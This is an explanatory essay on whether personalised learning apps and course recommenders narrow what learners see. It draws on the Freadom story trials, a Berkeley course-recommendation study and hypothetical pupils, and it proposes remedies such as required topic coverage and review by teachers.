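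Mina, a hypothetical seven-year-old, finishes nearly every animal story in her reading app and abandons about half of the others. An app that learns from what she finishes could soon show her only animal stories, all at the right level. She would like them, but whether the app was failing her would depend on what the stories are for. If the aim is fluent reading, animal stories may work well, because a child who knows about animals can often guess an unfamiliar word. If the aim is also to prepare her to read about other subjects, she may never meet words she needs, such as "harvest" or "election". Her dislike of other subjects is also uncertain, since she has seen few of them.

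Suppose Yusuf, the pupil who added fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, uses a maths app that sets only exercises it predicts he has at least a 70% chance of getting right. It puts his chance at 90% when the denominators are the same and about 30% when they differ, so he gets only the easy kind. His teacher then explains common denominators in class, and his real chance on the harder kind rises to 80%. The app's estimate stays at about 30% because he never gets to try one. An app that estimates each topic separately would not correct this error, but one with a single ability score for all of maths might eventually do so, since his right answers would raise the score.

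| | Mina's animal stories | Yusuf's easy fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | She enjoys them | He may be bored |
| Readiness | They suit her level | He is ready for harder exercises, but the app's estimate is out of date |
| Need | Depends on the purpose of her reading | Later maths depends on the missing topic |
| What could correct the app | A few well-chosen stories of other kinds | One or two exercises with different denominators |

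Yusuf's case is more serious because his class will go on to ratios and algebra whether or not he has practised the fractions those topics require, whereas Mina can pick up a book about the sea at any age.

### When a narrower range is good teaching

A week of easy fractions might have been what Yusuf needed before the lesson on common denominators. Beginners often have to practise one skill until it is secure. A new reader may benefit from several stories on one subject, because the same words recur. Older students narrow their work on purpose when they prepare for an exam or specialise in a degree. More variety can do harm if an app switches between fractions, angles and graphs so often that a pupil learns none of them properly.

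In these cases the narrow range is a means to another goal, and it ends when the learner reaches that goal. A teacher who gives Yusuf a week of easy fractions will then try him on something harder, but the app is not set up to do this.

Measures such as entropy can't distinguish good narrowing from bad, because they treat all topics as interchangeable. A school could instead measure coverage, the share of required topics that a pupil has practised enough. For example, the term's plan might require at least ten exercises each on adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions.

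| A pupil's 100 exercises | Entropy | Required topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 on each of the four required topics | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |
| 25 each on adding fractions, clocks, bar charts and shapes | 2 bits | 1 of 4 |
| 97 on adding fractions, 1 on each of the other three | 0.24 bits | 1 of 4 |

The pupils in the top two rows have equally varied exercises, but only one of them is learning what the plan requires.

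### Personalised stories on Freadom

Freadom is an app with short illustrated stories for Indian children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read English. Human editors used to choose the same stories for everyone in a grade. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that replaced the editors' choices in the app's Recommended Story section with choices made by matrix factorisation.

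The recommender learned from an engagement score for each story: 1 if the child finished it, 0.5 if the child started it but didn't finish, 0.3 if the child only opened the description, and 0 if the child skipped it. Each week it filled the section with the 15 stories that had the highest predicted scores, and it replaced stories once the child had started them.

The researchers randomly assigned 7,750 children who each already had at least 60 recorded interactions with stories. The trial ran for two weeks in the summer of 2021, and the results cover the roughly 3,000 children who opened the app in that time.

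| Average per child over two weeks | Editors' choices | Personalised section | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement in Recommended Story | 0.28 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Engagement across the app | 3.79 | 4.32 | 14% |
| Stories finished across the app | 1.89 | 2.25 | 19% |
| Minutes of reading across the app | 12.65 | 15.15 | 20% |

The 60% increase is from a low base. Even with personalisation, Recommended Story accounted for only about a tenth of children's engagement with the app. Across the whole app, children finished about a third of a story more per fortnight. The margin of error on the 14% figure just includes zero, though the evidence for an increase in finished stories is stronger.

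Only about a third of the extra engagement across the app came from the personalised section, and the rest came from sections whose content was the same for both groups. Stories that suited the children may have brought them back to the app more often, or chance may explain part of the difference.

The benefit went mainly to children with unusual tastes. Agrawal and colleagues counted a story as popular if it was in the quarter that children had finished most often before the trial, and a child as a niche reader if popular stories made up less than half of the child's reading. Personalisation raised engagement in the section by 0.33 points for niche readers and by 0.04 for the others, the latter indistinguishable from no effect. Among the most active children, the figures were 0.51 and −0.02. This makes sense because editors choose stories for the typical child, who therefore has less to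 gain from personalisation.

When editors chose the stories, niche readers and other readers saw equally popular ones. When the recommender chose them, niche readers saw somewhat less popular stories, with an average popularity rank of 379 compared with 343 for other readers. This could spread attention over more of the catalogue, but it doesn't show that any child read a wider range of stories.

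Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, followed the system for five months after its wider launch. Only some children were eligible for personalised stories, so the researchers compared those just above the eligibility threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise have been similar. The estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial, but most of the gains came in each child's first weeks. The predicted quality of the matches fell sharply as children used up the stories that suited them best, and the researchers conclude that the supply of stories came to limit the gains more than the algorithm did.

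Running out of stories that match a child's interests and reading level is bad for engagement, but it could widen her reading. If the app has 40 animal stories at Mina's level and she reads two a week, she will finish them in 20 weeks. The app will then have to offer her something else, and she will either try it or stop reading. Adding stories that connect animals with other subjects might keep her interested and widen her range.

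The 2022 paper did not measure learning. Freadom's developer assumes that reading more of its stories helps children learn, which is plausible because educators select the stories. But Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the stories a child is most likely to finish may not teach the most.

### Course recommendations at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley, has a recommender that suggests courses to students. Pardos and Jiang tested it in *Combating the Filter Bubble* (2019). At the time, a neural network trained on past enrolments predicted which courses each student was likely to take next. Such a system tends to recommend courses that similar students have already taken, but the university also wants students to explore.

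The researchers compared it with four alternatives, all of which looked for courses similar to one the student named as a favourite. One matched the words in course descriptions. The others combined descriptions with vectors learned from nine years of enrolments. Two courses have similar vectors if students tend to take them alongside the same other courses. Three of the four alternatives could suggest only one course per department.

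In the study, 70 undergraduates rated ten suggestions from each system, although only 50 rated the enrolment predictor because of a login fault. The scores are average agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | "I am interested in taking this course" | "This course was unexpected" | "I did not know about this course before" | "The course results were diverse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
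| Enrolment predictor | 3.57 | 2.18 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Closest match, any department | 3.62 | 2.09 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Closest match, one per department | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 4.21 |
| Analogy-based match, one per department | 2.85 | 3.47 | 3.31 | 4.29 |
| Word match, one per department | 2.90 | 3.55 | 3.90 | 4.23 |

Students already knew most of the courses that the enrolment predictor suggested. Pardos attributes this to a filter bubble, but a simpler explanation for at least part of it is that students would know about some of these courses anyway. Many students commented that the suggested courses were in their major, some that the courses met degree requirements, and seven that they were already taking them.

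The two closest-match systems give the clearest evidence about variety because they used the same model and differed only in the department limit. The limit raised the diversity score by 1.76 points and lowered interest by 0.62. Interest in suggestions from other departments dropped more steeply further down the list, so a few of them may work better than many.

Pardos averages surprise and interest to get a serendipity score. The systems with the department limit scored about 3.2 and the others about 2.9. But the average counts a point of surprise as equal to a point of interest, so a list of courses that everyone found unexpected (5) and hardly anyone wanted (1.5) would score 3.25, higher than all five systems. Surprise can also come from a poor match. Word matching recommended foreign language courses to some students who had named a course on programming languages.

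After the study, the researchers split the recommender into two pages. The "Requirements" page lists a student's unmet degree requirements and the courses that would satisfy them, sorted by how likely similar students are to take each one. For a favourite course, the "Explore" page shows five similar courses from the same department and five from other departments. With separate pages, required courses and interesting ones don't compete for space on the same list.

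### The argument that personalisation harms learners

The worry about personalised learning rests on four premises:

1. The system learns from engagement.
2. Engagement is a poor guide to what a learner needs.
3. The feedback loop narrows what the learner sees.
4. The narrowing costs the learner knowledge or later choices.

The premise about engagement is true of Freadom, but other systems learn from different behaviour. Berkeley's recommender learned from enrolments, and many maths apps learn from right and wrong answers. Weatherall (2026) says in *Learners in the Age of AI*, a report for the research partnership EdTech Hub, that many personalised-learning platforms in poorer countries report engagement figures instead of learning outcomes. This shows what companies measure, but not necessarily what their recommenders learn from. Yusuf's case suggests that the premise should be broader,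 because an app that learns from right and wrong answers can also keep a pupil on a narrow range of work.

To choose stories that help a child learn, the app needs to estimate both how likely she is to finish each story and how much she would learn from it. She learns nothing from a story she doesn't read, but engagement alone is a poor way to rank stories. Suppose Mina has a 90% chance of finishing an animal story that would teach her one new word, and a 60% chance of finishing a harvest story that would teach her four. The expected gains are 0.9 and 2.4 words, so the harvest story is the better choice even though she is less likely to finish it. A third story with ten new words and a 5% chance of being finished would have an expected gain of only half a word.

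Learners' practice scores can rise a great deal without any gain in learning. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised maths with a standard chatbot, a tutoring version designed not to give direct answers, or their notes and textbooks. The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the textbook group in a later exam without it. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. The trial tested help with exercises rather than the choice of exercises.

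The evidence for narrowing comes mainly from outside education. Personalisation made Spotify users' podcast listening less varied, and *The Editor and the Algorithm* reports a similar reduction among news readers that was reinforced over time. The Freadom results concern the popularity of stories, and the Berkeley study looked at a single point in time, so neither shows that a feedback loop narrowed what learners saw.

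Defenders of personalisation can reply that schools limit the loop in ways a music service does not. Teachers set work, a curriculum requires certain topics, and prerequisites determine the order. This reply is persuasive for the systems described here. On Freadom, about nine tenths of children's engagement was outside the personalised section. At Berkeley, degree rules applied whatever the recommender suggested, and the recommender's traffic was equivalent to about a fifth of the undergraduate population.

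The reply is weaker where an app replaces teaching. Weatherall reports that AI personalisation works best when teachers are closely involved, but that it also appeals to governments that are short of teachers. The pupils who depend most on the app may therefore have the least help from teachers. Prerequisites can also make the loop worse. Suppose Yusuf must pass a test on fractions before he can start ratios. If the app never sets the exercises he needs to pass, he can't move on to ratios, even though the prerequisite was meant to protect him.

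A similar problem could arise at university. The OECD report describes early research in which conscientious students tended to do well even with heavy workloads, while less conscientious ones were more likely to struggle. It suggests that advisers could tailor their recommendations to the workload each student can probably handle. This could spare some students a bad term, but it could also steer others away from demanding courses because of a personality score, without anyone finding out whether they could have coped.

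The premise about lasting harm has the least direct evidence, because none of these recommender studies followed learners long enough to see what they later knew or chose. The likely harm depends on what learners miss. It is high if they miss a maths topic that others build on, and probably low if they miss a kind of story that a child can find in a library. Missing a university course is somewhere in between, because a student who discovers a subject in the final year may be too late to take the courses that lead to a degree in it.

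The argument therefore applies strongly to an app that uses its own predictions to set a pupil's level, without a teacher checking, in a subject where topics build on one another, but only weakly to a row of optional stories in an app where editors control the other sections.

### Remedies in education

A school can decide what every pupil must cover and let the recommender personalise the rest, such as the order of the topics, the difficulty of the exercises and the choice of examples. Mina's school could require one story in five to be about something other than animals, and the app could pick the ones she is most likely to enjoy, perhaps starting with a war story that has a horse in it. Similarly, on Berkeley's "Requirements" page, the university sets the requirements and the algorithm only sorts the courses that meet them.

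Coverage should count what pupils have understood, not just what appeared on the screen. Children using the Freadom app finished only a minority of the stories they looked at. The app offers an optional quiz of three to five questions after each story, which could provide evidence of comprehension. But children who take an optional quiz may differ from those who skip it, so a school would need to make some quizzes compulsory.

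Deliberate variety works best when it is aimed at a particular doubt. In a course with 50 topics, random exploration would rarely reach the one that Yusuf's app has wrong. Suppose instead that the app occasionally tests a topic it has been holding back. It starts with a 30% chance that he has mastered different denominators, and assumes that pupils who have mastered them get such exercises right 80% of the time and others 10% of the time. If he gets one right, the chance that he has mastered the topic becomes

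(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

A second right answer would raise the estimate to 96%. The app would then predict a 78% chance of success on the next such exercise, which is above its 70% threshold, so two right answers would be enough for it to start setting these exercises. If he got the first one wrong, the estimate would fall to 9%, and he would have lost only a few minutes.

Teachers can often correct such an error faster, but only if they can see what the app is leaving out. Telling Yusuf's teacher that he has had no exercises with different denominators for four weeks, because the app predicts he would fail, would be more useful than listing the exercises he has completed, which would look like good progress. The teacher, having just taught the topic, could then overrule the prediction. The app should record teachers' decisions separately, since a story that Mina finishes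 because her teacher set it is weak evidence that she likes the subject.

The OECD report describes one way to leave the decision with a person. In a study by Lekan and Pardos, a language model used 33 first-year students' answers about their interests and career goals to suggest majors to 25 academic advisers instead of to the students. The advisers rated the suggestions favourably but chose exactly the same major only 33% of the time. This shows how much an adviser's judgement can change the outcome, though the other suggestions were not necessarily bad, since several majors may suit one student.

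Human control also has limits. In another study in the report, by Ren and colleagues, people matched teaching materials to curriculum categories. With suggestions from an AI system, they took half as long but were 35% less accurate than when they worked alone, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Busy teachers might accept an app's choices in the same way.

Giving learners information is sometimes better than filtering their options. At a large American university, official credit hours explained only 6% of the variation in how heavy students found their course workloads, while records such as the number of assignments explained 36%. A recommender could use such records to hide demanding courses from students it considers unprepared, or show everyone the expected workload and let them decide.

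Schools can also motivate pupils without matching every item to their tastes. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, tested a reading contest on Freadom with about 9,300 pupils from 138 schools. Half of the schools or slightly more took part in the contest, which offered books to the 1,000 pupils who read the most stories. Their pupils finished 45% more stories than pupils at the other schools during the contest and 75% more in the 12 weeks after it ended, although the later difference was only 0.3 stories per pupil. Both groups had the same system for selecting stories. Counting stories gives pupils a reason to choose short ones. A school that wanted pupils to read more widely could award extra points for each new kind of story.
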